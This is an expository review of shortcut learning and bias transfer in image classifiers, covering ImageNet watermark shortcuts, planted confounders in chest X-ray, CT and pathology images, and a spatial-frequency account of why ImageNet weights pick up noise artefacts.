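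The last two columns give the change in accuracy, overall and on cartons, in percentage points, when the watermark is added. The large transformers lost far less accuracy overall than the ResNet-50s, but those trained only on ImageNet gained almost as much on cartons as the ResNet-50s did. Writing across an object seems to disrupt these transformers less, but they still seem to associate it with cartons. Training without labels did not remove the association either, though MoCo-v3 and MAE both used ImageNet's labels afterwards, for the final layer or for fine-tuning.

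The models with the smallest gains on cartons were trained on much larger datasets. CLIP was trained without ImageNet's labels but still gained 12 points, though this is a difference of only six images because each class has 50 validation images. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web dataset used to train other versions of CLIP, so the correlation exists on the web as well as in ImageNet.

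Wrong "carton" predictions explain only part of the ResNet-50's drop in accuracy, which fell by 26.7 points while the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The watermark may also lower accuracy by obscuring objects, and it affects other classes. *Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) added random strings of characters to 998 photographs and tested which class scores changed in 20 pretrained networks. Chinese characters also raised the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese characters.

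### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

Li and colleagues then tried to suppress the watermark, texture and background shortcuts one at a time. They retrained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 on altered photographs.

| Photographs used for retraining | Gain on cartons with watermark | Loss on repainted photographs | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
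| With watermarks added at random | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Repainted | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| With changed backgrounds | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

All figures are percentage points, and lower is better. Each treatment weakened the shortcut it targeted but made at least one other measure worse, which Li and colleagues compare to whack-a-mole. The side effects are small. The rise from 30 to 36 on cartons amounts to three photographs, and the background gap never grew by more than half a point.

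The artificial dataset UrbanCars gives stronger evidence. A network has to tell city cars from country cars, each pasted onto a background next to another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95 percent of the time. Some of the training methods use labels that record the background, the object or both. The method in the table is one of these, and it gives more weight to the combinations with the most errors.

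| Labels used against shortcuts | Loss when the background is uncommon | Loss when the object is uncommon | Loss when both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Discouraging a network from using the background more than doubled the drop in accuracy caused by an uncommon object. Discouraging it from using the object likewise increased the drop caused by an uncommon background. The object still predicts the label 95 percent of the time, so training a network not to use the background can make it rely more on the object.

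In the first row, changing one cue at a time caused drops of 15 and 11 points, but changing both caused a drop of 69, because each shortcut can substitute for the other. Tests that alter a single cue can therefore greatly underestimate how much a network depends on shortcuts.

Li and colleagues reduced all three ImageNet shortcuts together by training a separate final layer for each kind of altered photograph and using another small classifier to weight those layers. The gain on cartons fell to 10 points and the background gap to 3.8. The method works only for shortcuts the developer already knows about. *MiMu* (2025), which trained transformers on ImageNet-9 images with added watermarks, leaves the interaction between shortcuts as an open problem. As of November 2026, there was still no theory of when suppressing one shortcut strengthens another, according to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026).

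### Why a shortcut can outlast fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes an ImageNet network on other images may never show it another watermark or feeder. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why this might preserve a shortcut. Let $w$ be the classifier's weights after pretraining. Each step of fine-tuning on a target image $x_i$ with label $y_i$ (0 or 1) changes them to

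$$w - \eta\,\big(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Every change is a multiple of a target image. Now let $v$ be the pattern of a shortcut that is absent from the target data, in the sense that $v\cdot x_i = 0$ for every image. Then $w\cdot v$, the classifier's response to the shortcut, stays exactly as it was after pretraining, however long fine-tuning lasts. This is exact only for a linear model, and methods that steadily shrink all weights would weaken the response.

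### Planting a yellow square in ImageNet

Salman and colleagues tested the idea by adding a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and leaving the labels unchanged. They pretrained one ResNet-18 on these images and another on the originals, then adapted both to a range of other datasets with no squares in them. In one version they froze the backbone and trained only a new final layer. In the other they trained every layer. They measured how often adding the square spoiled a correct answer:

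$$\Pr\big[\,C(T(x))\neq y \;\big|\; C(x)=y\,\big]$$

Here $C$ is the classifier and $T$ adds the square. The network pretrained on unaltered images is a necessary control, because a square can also cause errors by hiding part of an object.

With a frozen backbone, the planted network was more sensitive to the square than the control on every target dataset. This can happen even when the target classes don't include dogs, because the square still changes the backbone's features, and the new final layer, which was not trained on that change, can misclassify the image as a result.

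Full fine-tuning reduced the sensitivity to the square but did not remove it. How often the square appeared in pretraining affected the original network but had no clear effect on the adapted one. The researchers repeated the test with other architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under full fine-tuning, all of them were less affected by the square than ResNet-18, so the main experiments may overstate the effect for other networks.

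They then put squares in the target data too, spread evenly over the classes so that the squares did not predict the class. Full fine-tuning now removed the bias, but training only the final layer did not.

### People, faces and chain-link fences

A yellow square is an artificial cue, so Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural ones. They trained a network to tell dogs from cats with photographs in which people often appeared beside dogs but never beside cats, then fine-tuned it on photographs without people. In another test, the task was to judge age from faces. The pretraining data over-represented older men and younger women, and the target data contained only women.

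| Cue from pretraining | Target data | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Persisted | Persisted, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly | Partly persisted | Removed |
| People beside dogs | No people | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender as a sign of age | Women only | Persisted | Persisted |

With a frozen backbone, the gender bias also persisted when the target data had equal numbers of men and women, young and old.

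Their last experiment used an ordinary network pretrained on unaltered ImageNet data. They adapted it to CIFAR-10 and overlaid a chain-link pattern on the test images. Its predictions shifted heavily towards one class, both with a frozen backbone and with full fine-tuning. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not react this way. A yellow circle, which ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls, had a similar effect. The unaltered pretraining data makes the result realistic, but a chain-link pattern is good evidence of a chain-link fence. The experiment shows that sensitivity to one class's features can persist and cause errors on another task. None of these studies tested the hummingbird class's feeder shortcut after adapting a network to a new task.

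Bykov and colleagues partly tested whether the carton watermark shortcut survives transfer, using a frozen backbone. They moved a DenseNet-161 to Caltech-256, another collection of everyday objects, and found that some of the new class scores responded to Chinese characters. Removing the 0.5 percent of features most sensitive to the characters greatly reduced the response, and removing up to 10 percent had no significant effect on accuracy. This fix takes little effort, but a developer has to know which cue to look for.

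### When the target data correct the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They pretrained one ResNet-50 to recognise gender in photographs of faces and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively, then fine-tuned all layers of each on 1,024 images to detect another attribute. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in false positives, such as detecting bags under the eyes where there are none. After fine-tuning, the gender network was more biased than all of the other three for 4 of the 11 attributes, and no more biased for the other 7.

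The inherited bias was stronger when the attribute correlated strongly with gender and when it was harder to see than gender. The bias faded with more target data. The gender network and the control became equally biased at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Small changes to the target data could correct much of the bias. In one case, women made up 20 percent of the training faces with bags under their eyes. Raising their share to 30 percent cut the difference in false positives from 46 to 27 points for a self-supervised network, with the AUC unchanged at 0.88. At 40 percent, the difference was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85.

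Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze layers. That fits the experiment with evenly spread squares but does not explain why some biases also survived full fine-tuning. The linear example suggests that the target data also mattered. Wang and Russakovsky's target data contained both men and women, so training could correct the use of gender, but in target data without squares or people, the biases involving them caused no errors for training to correct.

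Later work has added little direct evidence on images. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, describes the literature as mostly about language and names Salman and colleagues as the only exception, but it overlooks Wang and Russakovsky. The closest recent test, *From Global to Local* (2025), compared ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different degrees of social bias, and found no consistent link between that bias and bias after further training. Ten models is a small sample for detecting such a link, and social bias in a model that handles text and images may behave differently from a watermark shortcut. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of shortcut research, it is unclear how to reduce shortcuts in networks that are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

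### Text detectors in a chest X-ray network

The experiments with squares, people, faces and fences all used natural images. The most direct medical evidence comes from *DORA* (2022), an earlier paper led by Bykov. In an ImageNet-trained DenseNet-121, the researchers found one unit that responded to Latin letters and another that responded to Chinese characters. They then fine-tuned every layer on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. The Latin unit distinguished images with added text from those without it with an AUC of 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.81 after. The Chinese unit behaved similarly.

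This shows that full fine-tuning on medical images can leave a detector for an irrelevant cue almost intact, but not that the network used the detector to diagnose anything. A feeder detector would do little harm in radiology because X-rays don't contain feeders, but they often carry letters and other markings. If those markings go with a diagnosis in the target data, fine-tuning may keep a detector for them and give it more weight, because it helps predict the diagnosis.

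*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a similar case in a ViT for chest X-rays. One attention head, a component that determines which image patches exchange information, concentrated on corner annotations in 123 images. It still did so in 122 of them after fine-tuning of the last two layers and in 121 after full fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to corner annotations being useful for the task when a dataset follows consistent conventions. Training on the X-rays could therefore sustain the head's focus on annotations, so its persistence is not evidence that it came from ImageNet.

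Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that cues inherited from ImageNet would matter most when there are few target images, the marking is strongly correlated with the disease, and the disease is harder to see than the marking. Small medical datasets can easily meet all three conditions. To find out whether ImageNet weights then cause more wrong diagnoses, an experimenter would have to fine-tune networks with different starting weights on the same scans, in which the marking is correlated with the disease, and test them on scans in which it is not.

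## Planted confounders in chest X-rays and CT scans

*Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ImageNet weights make a diagnostic network more likely to learn a confounder. It compared networks fine-tuned on the same scans, starting from either ImageNet weights or weights pretrained on RadImageNet, a labelled collection of over a million CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

Earlier comparisons had mostly judged pretrained weights by ordinary accuracy. *Cats, not CAT scans* (van den Brandt, Fok and colleagues, 2021) compared nine source datasets, natural and medical, on skin lesions, children's chest X-rays and lymph node tissue. ImageNet gave the highest AUC on all three, but the test images were i.i.d., and such images do not expose shortcuts. The paper also describes a review of 12 earlier comparisons, of which three favoured a medical source, three favoured a natural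 one and two found no difference.

### A taxonomy of medical confounders

A confounder can come from the patient or from the way a hospital made the image. Juodelyte and colleagues divide each of these groups in two.

| Level | Kind | Examples | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographic | Sex, age, race | Patient sex |
| Patient | Anatomical | Differences in organs, bodies or the form of a disease | Patient sex, as a stand-in |
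| Environment | External | Hospital devices, tags on the image | A tag |
| Environment | Imaging | Noise, motion blur, differences in intensity | Denoising, Poisson noise |

The difference between demographic and anatomical confounders matters when removing one, because a developer who knows the visible cause can correct for it directly. In a photograph of a mole, for example, a network has no access to the patient's ethnicity but can use skin colour.

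The researchers placed the tag, a small piece of text, in the upper left of the image, far enough from the edges that the random shifts and zooms of training would not cut it off. They denoised images with a low-pass filter, which converts an image into spatial frequencies, deletes the highest ones and converts the rest back. This smooths the finest detail, much as noise reduction in commercial scanners does.

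Poisson noise comes from the random arrival of photons. If a machine sends $N_0$ photons along a ray, and $a$ is the total attenuation by the tissue in the way, the detector records on average

$$\lambda = N_0\, e^{-a}$$

photons, and the count varies around this with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. The researchers set $N_0$ to 20 million. Where 1 percent of the photons get through, the detector expects 200,000 and is typically off by about 450, or 0.2 percent. At the settings they used, people could see neither the noise nor the denoising.

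### Moving the confounder to the negative cases

When the confounder was the tag, denoising or noise, the task was to detect a lung mass in a chest X-ray or a CT slice. The CT slices without a mass came from near the lesion in the same patients, so the two classes looked much alike. When the confounder was patient sex, the task was to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in chest X-rays.

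During fine-tuning, each positive case received the artificial confounder with a probability $p$ of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and negative cases did not receive it. The i.i.d. test images followed the same rule. In the o.o.d. test, the researchers moved the confounder from the positive cases to all the negative cases. They applied the same design to patient sex by selecting patients so that women were over-represented among the positive cases in training.

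A tagged training image therefore always showed a mass, even at $p = 0.1$. In the CT data, where half the slices had a mass, every tagged slice had one at $p = 0.5$, as did one in three untagged slices. Raising $p$ made the tag more common but not a more reliable sign of disease. In hospital data, a marking is rarely this reliable, since some healthy patients will have it too.

The researchers fine-tuned all layers of four CNNs, including ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They present the results for ResNet-50 and report similar ones for the other three.

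### What an AUC of 0.02 means

On i.i.d. test images, the two sources gave similar AUCs, which rose as the confounder became more common. On o.o.d. images, the AUC fell, usually much more with ImageNet weights. The table gives the o.o.d. results for CT.

| Confounder | Pretraining | AUC, confounder absent from training | AUC, confounder on every positive training case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | ImageNet | 0.84 | 0.02 |
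| Tag | RadImageNet | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Denoising | ImageNet | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Denoising | RadImageNet | 0.83 | 0.60 |

An AUC of 0.02 means that a random slice with a mass gets a higher score than a random slice without one in only 2 percent of pairs. A network that had learned nothing would have an AUC of about 0.5, so chance doesn't explain the result. The network ranks slices by the tag, which in this test is on the slices without a mass. Its AUC for detecting the tag would be 0.98.

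The 0.22 for RadImageNet is also a reversed ranking, since the network ranked the wrong slice higher in 78 percent of pairs. RadImageNet weights reduced the damage from the tag, but the network still learned the shortcut. The RadImageNet network stayed above chance only with denoising.

The networks in the third column had not seen any confounder in training, so the tag and denoising rows differ only in the test images. With ImageNet weights, tagging the negative slices left the AUC at 0.84, but denoising them lowered it to 0.70. The network apparently gave denoised slices higher scores for a mass even though nothing in its training had linked denoising to disease. The RadImageNet network hardly did this.

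The reversed test is also the harshest possible one. Suppose that a hospital instead put tags on half of its patients' scans at random. In half of all pairs of a positive and a negative case, both scans would have a tag or neither would. In a quarter, only the positive case would have one, as in training, and in the last quarter only the negative case would. The AUC is then

$$A_{\text{random}} = \tfrac12 A_{\text{same}} + \tfrac14 A_{\text{as trained}} + \tfrac14 A_{\text{reversed}}$$

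If both networks scored 0.84 on pairs where the tag makes no difference and 1 on pairs that match the training data, the ImageNet network would have an AUC of about 0.68 and the RadImageNet network about 0.73. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 5. On the same assumptions, the gap for denoising would shrink from 59 points to about 15. RadImageNet would still be the better choice, but by a much smaller margin than on the reversed test. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) avoids this problem by using balanced as well as reversed test sets. It studies patient sex as a confounder in detecting fluid around the lungs, with about 100,000 training X-rays.

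### Patient sex, and the exception for noise

On chest X-rays, the o.o.d. AUC also fell further with ImageNet weights when the confounder was the tag, denoising or patient sex. Sex is the most realistic of these because the researchers only selected patients and added nothing to the images. The gap between the two sources was smaller for sex than for the artificial confounders but still statistically significant (p-values between 0.008 and 0.032).

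Poisson noise on X-rays was the exception. Networks from both sources relied on it heavily, and RadImageNet had no advantage. On CT, the RadImageNet network was again more robust.

Noise in an X-ray changes each pixel independently and gives a fine grain. A CT slice is reconstructed from many projections, so noise in the projections spreads into streaks. To test whether this difference explained the exception, Juodelyte and colleagues added grain directly to the CT slices. But real CT slices already contain noise, so the network had to distinguish more noise from less. To match this in X-rays, the researchers set $N_0$ to 20 million for positive cases and 10 million for negative ones.

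Both sources lost less accuracy in these tests, presumably because judging the amount of noise is harder than detecting it. RadImageNet was still more robust on CT and no better on X-rays, so the form of the noise does not explain the exception. The researchers suggest that RadImageNet's lack of X-rays left its networks without features that could resist this kind of grain. That can't be the whole explanation, since RadImageNet also lacked X-rays in the tag and denoising tests, where it did better than ImageNet.

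*Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (2024) reports the same overall pattern. The two sources give similar i.i.d. results, but ImageNet gives worse o.o.d. results. The paper connects this pattern to the image frequencies that each network learns first.

### Whether ImageNet weights are the cause

The RadImageNet networks trained for an average of 141 epochs (passes through the training images), and the ImageNet networks for 72. The longer training may have given the RadImageNet networks more time to learn what a mass looks like. Alternatively, the shortcut may have shortened the ImageNet networks' training. Each run stopped after 30 epochs without improvement on validation images, which also contained the confounder, so a network that found the tag quickly would soon have stopped improving. Comparing the number of epochs at $p = 0$, where there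 was no shortcut, would help separate the two explanations.

Networks that started from random weights are the natural control, but their results are hard to interpret. On X-rays, their o.o.d. AUC stayed steady as $p$ rose. This is weak evidence of robustness, because only 30 percent of the X-rays showed a mass and these networks tended to call every image negative. On CT, where the classes were balanced, their AUC fell about as far as that of the ImageNet networks.

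On CT, a network that started from random weights, and so had learned nothing from photographs, relied on the confounders about as much as one pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet pretraining may therefore add no risk of its own on CT, and the difference between ImageNet and RadImageNet may come from some protection that RadImageNet gives. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks pick up the tag because letters help to identify classes such as computer keyboards. This fits the text detectors that Bykov and colleagues found in a chest X-ray network, although a network evidently doesn't need ImageNet to learn a tag.

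The datasets were also very small. The lung mass task had 248 X-rays for training and validation and 83 for testing. Only about 25 of the test X-rays showed a mass, so misranking a single positive case can move the AUC by up to 4 points. The CT test set, with 1,710 slices, is much more dependable, but the networks trained on only 500. The researchers kept the training sets small to imitate clinical conditions. With more data, a network might learn more about the disease, at least if some positive cases lack the confounder.

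The planted tags were all identical, and so were the filters, whereas real markings vary between hospitals and machines. A uniform cue is easier to learn, so the large drops may overstate the danger from real markings. Such tests can also use natural confounders. For *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 features of patients, machines and scanning protocols in breast MRI and built datasets around the two strongest confounders, magnetic field strength and image orientation.

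All four networks were CNNs. Juodelyte and colleagues expected similar results from transformers, which reuse more of their pretrained features than CNNs do. Suhail and Sethi found that ViTs were the most susceptible to their planted patches and CNNs the least. Their study used no medical images, so it is only weak evidence of how transformers would behave on scans, but it is a reason to test them.

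### Chest drains and medical foundation models

Since 2024, many developers have moved to foundation models, which are large networks pretrained for reuse on many tasks. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have fine-tuned ImageNet, DINO-type and medical weights in the same way on the same confounded scans, though newer studies each cover part of this comparison.

The closest paper is *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026), which studies pneumothorax, a disease in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on X-rays. A drain therefore often means that a doctor has already diagnosed the patient, and a network that relies on it will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

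In the training data, 75 percent of the positive cases had a drain and 75 percent of the negative ones did not. The table gives the AUC on test cases that follow this pattern and on cases that reverse it.

| Network | Pretraining | Layers trained | Pattern as in training | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | All | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| MedSigLIP | Medical foundation model | New final layers | 0.893 | 0.568 |
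| MedImageInsight | Medical foundation model | New final layers | 0.898 | 0.642 |

The ImageNet network again ranked the reversed cases worse than chance, this time with a real confounder that had many exceptions in training. Artificial tags alone therefore do not explain the large effects in the 2024 experiment. Both medical models stayed above chance but lost more than 25 points.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the researchers fine-tuned every layer of the DenseNet but froze the medical backbones. Fine-tuning lets a network learn to detect drains better, while a classifier on a frozen backbone can only use the features the backbone already has. The medical models might do as badly if fully fine-tuned, and a frozen DenseNet might do better. Two smaller problems are that the test set had only 100 images and that most of the drain labels came from another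 network. Kina and Petersen kept only the cases in which that network was most confident, so the drains were probably easier to see than usual.

They also found that the DenseNet had learned more about pneumothorax than its score of 0.226 suggests. They adjusted its outputs separately for patients with and without drains, to what they would be if the disease were equally common in both groups. If 75 percent of patients with a drain have the disease, a predicted probability of 0.75 adds no information beyond the presence of the drain, so it becomes 0.5. If 25 percent of patients without a drain have it, a prediction of 0.25 for one of them also becomes 0.5. The adjustment raised the DenseNet's AUC on the reversed cases to 0.73 without retraining, but lowered its AUC on the other cases to 0.73 as well. The method works only if someone records whether each new patient has a drain.

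With the same adjustment, the medical models scored 0.87 and 0.89 on the reversed cases and 0.76 and 0.73 on the others. Their features therefore seem to contain more usable evidence of pneumothorax than the DenseNet's. This supports medical pretraining better than the unadjusted scores do.

Other studies compare how well models detect pneumothorax in patients with and without drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found that all but one of the tested models did better when a drain was present, using a measure based on precision and recall. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found only a small difference for MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. Its frozen ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

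The small difference is not evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. Each group included patients with and without pneumothorax, but either all of them had drains or none did. A network that detected only drains could not rank the patients within either group, so it would score 0.5 in both. A test can reveal reliance on drains by comparing sick patients without drains to healthy patients with them, as Kina and Petersen's reversed cases do. The automatic drain labels were also unreliable. Of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues examined in detail, three had a drain that the label had missed.

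One disease can also act as a shortcut for another. *RoentMod* (2025) uses an image generator to add a single finding, such as fluid in the lungs, to normal chest X-rays. This changed every tested model's predictions for other diseases. The predictions of the foundation model ELIXR-B changed strongly. Those of another foundation model, Ark+, changed least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding. Some of these changes may come from the editing, since a generator can alter more of the image than the intended finding.

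### DINO-type backbones on chest X-rays

There is less evidence on DINO-type models. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares the ordinary classification performance of ImageNet, DINOv2 and DINOv3 weights on 816,183 chest X-rays from seven datasets. That measure did not distinguish ImageNet from RadImageNet in the 2024 experiment.

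*From Adults to Children* (2026) compares a better-matched pair of models. DINOv2 learned from natural images and RAD-DINO from chest X-rays, but they have the same backbone, size and adaptation budget. The paper tests how they handle a shift from adult to child patients, but it plants no confounder, and the adult and child images also come from different datasets. It treats the differences between models as associations.

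In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features of seven backbones, including ResNet-50, DINOv2, RAD-DINO and MedSigLIP, contain information about patients' sex, age and race. In each backbone, six to eight of 13 detection methods found information about sex. Three of the 13 methods also gave false positives on artificial data, and excluding them lowers the count to three to five of ten. No kind of pretraining removed the information, so a classifier built on any of these backbones could learn to use sex as a shortcut, though whether it does depends on the training data.

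### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

The newer work closest in design to the 2024 experiment uses microscope images of tissue. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the colour of a slide can reveal which hospital it came from. If one hospital contributes most of the tumours, a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, trained simple classifiers on the frozen features of 20 pathology models. They strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis in steps, from none to perfect, while keeping the number of images from each hospital and each class the same. They tested the classifiers on balanced data.

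They also measured the features directly. For each image, they found the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from another hospital, at an average distance $d_{\text{bio}}$, and the five nearest with another diagnosis from the same hospital, at an average distance $d_{\text{hosp}}$. The margin is

$$\frac{d_{\text{hosp}} - d_{\text{bio}}}{d_{\text{hosp}} + d_{\text{bio}}}$$

A model's margin is positive when tissue of the same kind lies closer together than tissue from the same hospital. On lymph node images from two hospitals, the median margin ranged from 0.20 for the best pathology models to −0.44 for the worst. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy to the planted link, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets.

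The researchers included a DINOv2 model trained on natural images as a control. Its median margin on the lymph node images was 0.05, higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models. It beat one pathology model on one of the other two datasets and seven on the other. Medical pretraining therefore does not reliably make features less dependent on the hospital, and some pathology models seem to have learned hospital signatures particularly well. But DINOv2 was also worse than most of the pathology models at recognising the tissue, and the correlations with lost accuracy do not include it.

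The differences between medical models are large in whole-slide classification too. Grisi and colleagues tested four whole-slide models, which lost between 6.5 and 24.5 percent of their above-chance accuracy when averaged over all strengths of the link between hospital and diagnosis. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) reports that performance fell substantially for most combinations of model and dataset as the link grew stronger, although CONCH and KEEP held up well on breast cancer slides. A developer who replaces ImageNet weights with medical ones would still need to test the particular model against the confounders in the data.

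## Why ImageNet weights pick up noise and denoising in medical scans

In *Source Matters*, networks with ImageNet weights learned to use noise and denoising too slight for people to see. *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging*, by some of the same researchers, proposed that this happens because ImageNet weights make a network sensitive to fine detail, which is what noise and denoising mostly change. To test this, the researchers compared scans, artefacts and networks by spatial frequency.

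### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how often brightness rises and falls across an image. A sky that darkens gradually has a low spatial frequency, and fur has a high one. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest possible stripes are one pixel wide, so the light-dark pattern repeats 112 times.

The Fourier transform describes any image as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, direction, strength and position. Removing the high-frequency waves blurs the image, while removing the low-frequency ones leaves mostly edges and fine patterns.

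The researchers summarised these waves in a curve called the power spectrum density (PSD). For each frequency, it adds up the strength of the waves in all directions:

$$\text{PSD}(\omega) = \int_0^{2\pi} \big|\mathcal{F}(X)(\omega\cos\phi,\ \omega\sin\phi)\big|\, d\phi$$

Here $X$ is the image, $\mathcal{F}(X)$ its Fourier transform, $\omega$ the frequency and $\phi$ the direction. "Power" normally means the squared magnitude, but this formula doesn't square it. The curve shows how much fine detail an image has, but not where that detail is or whether it forms an outline.

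### Noise in CT and denoising in MRI

The researchers pretrained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet and another on RadImageNet, then fine-tuned both on two small datasets.

| | CT | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Benign or malignant | Healthy or injured ligament |
| Training images | 375 | 375 |
| Validation images | 125 | 125 |
| Test images | 1,033 | 871 |
| Artefact | Photon noise | Denoising |

The researchers added the noise to the CT projections. They denoised the MRI scans with non-local means, which averages pixels with similar surroundings, smoothing grain while keeping most edges. As in the earlier experiment, the artefact appeared on some of the positive training images and on all the negative images in the out-of-distribution test.

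Again, the ImageNet network did much worse only on out-of-distribution images. Networks that started from random weights are a poor control because their results varied so much between the five repetitions.

### Learning priority

The researchers measured which frequencies a network is sensitive to using a method from *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (Lin, Gao and Sang, 2022). The method starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives how much the network's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These values form a map the size of the image, and the PSD of that map is the network's learning priority.

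The name comes from tracking this curve during training. When Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the peak moved from low to high frequencies within about 20 passes through the images. In a finished network, the curve shows which frequencies the error is sensitive to now, which may not be the ones the network learned first. The well-known theory that networks learn low frequencies first is about how quickly a network's output changes with its input, not the detail in an image, as *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) points out.

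A short calculation shows why learning priority could matter for shortcuts. Suppose someone adds a faint artefact $a$ to a scan. If $g$ is the gradient map, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_{p} g(p)\,a(p) \;\propto\; \sum_{\omega} \overline{G(\omega)}\,A(\omega)$$

The first sum runs over pixels and the second over all waves, where $G$ and $A$ are the Fourier transforms of $g$ and $a$. If the network is sensitive only to frequencies that the artefact lacks, every product in the second sum is zero, and the artefact has almost no effect. If the frequencies overlap, the artefact can have an effect, but the waves may be out of step and cancel. The bar over $G$ accounts for this alignment, which the PSD discards. Overlapping PSDs are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a faint artefact to have much effect.

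The ImageNet network was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and the RadImageNet network to low ones. Subtracting the original scans from the altered ones showed that both artefacts were mainly in the middle and high frequencies, so they overlapped more with the range the ImageNet network was most sensitive to. Fine-tuning moved the sensitivity peaks towards higher frequencies, but each network's sensitivity curve still resembled its curve before fine-tuning.

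An ImageNet network can therefore detect the artefact early in fine-tuning. Another experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests that whether it then uses the artefact depends on the labels. They strengthened the high frequencies in CIFAR-10 images, then tested networks on images with only the high frequencies left. Accuracy was 68.2 percent when they used different filters for each class and 15.5 percent when they used the same filters for every class, compared with 27.2 percent for a network trained and tested on the original images. Strengthening a frequency helped a network classify by it only when the change also indicated the class.

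### Editing the pretraining images

So far, the link between learning priority and shortcuts is a correlation across two networks that differ in many ways. The researchers therefore edited the pretraining images to change each network's learning priority.

They removed the high frequencies from ImageNet. Many classes look too similar to separate without fine detail, so they also merged the 1,000 classes into three ("living thing", "artifact" and "miscellaneous") to make sure training would work.

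They did the opposite to RadImageNet, dividing every wave by its own strength:

$$I_n = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{F}(I)}{|\mathcal{F}(I)|}\right)$$

If a broad wave in a scan $I$ is 100 times as strong as a fine one, the two waves are equally strong in $I_n$. The waves keep their positions, so outlines remain. The researchers then restored each image's original average brightness and contrast.

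Both edits had the predicted effect. The network pretrained on filtered ImageNet had a learning priority similar to the original RadImageNet network's and was at least as robust to the artefacts. The network pretrained on flattened RadImageNet became more sensitive to high frequencies and learned the shortcut.

This is good evidence that the pretraining images affect robustness, but weaker evidence that frequency is the reason. The filtered ImageNet network also had a much easier task. Separating living things from man-made objects doesn't require the fine markings that distinguish two terriers, so merging the classes could have reduced the network's sensitivity to fine detail even without the filter. Pretraining another network on unfiltered ImageNet with the same three classes would show how much of the effect comes from the filter.

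The RadImageNet edit is more convincing because it left the classes unchanged. However, flattened scans look very different from the fine-tuning scans, so the network may have learned fewer features useful for diagnosis. It would then be more likely to use the artefact, whatever its frequency.

A better test would use a low-frequency artefact, such as the gradual shading that some MRI scanners produce. If the explanation is right, RadImageNet weights should be more vulnerable to it than ImageNet weights. The X-ray results in *Source Matters* are already hard to reconcile with this explanation, since RadImageNet had no advantage there even though the noise was fine-grained. The researchers also leave open whether their explanation extends to markers or patient sex.

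### What fine-tuning changes

The explanation holds only if the filters in a network's early layers survive fine-tuning. Raghu and colleagues tested this in 2019 with canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely the features of two networks vary together across the same images. They trained pairs of ResNet-50s, starting each pair either from the same ImageNet weights or from different random weights.

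| Part of the network | Similarity, same ImageNet weights | Similarity, different random weights |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.865 | 0.647 |
| Block 1 | 0.559 | 0.369 |
| Block 2 | 0.421 | 0.277 |
| Block 3 | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Block 4 | 0.313 | 0.276 |

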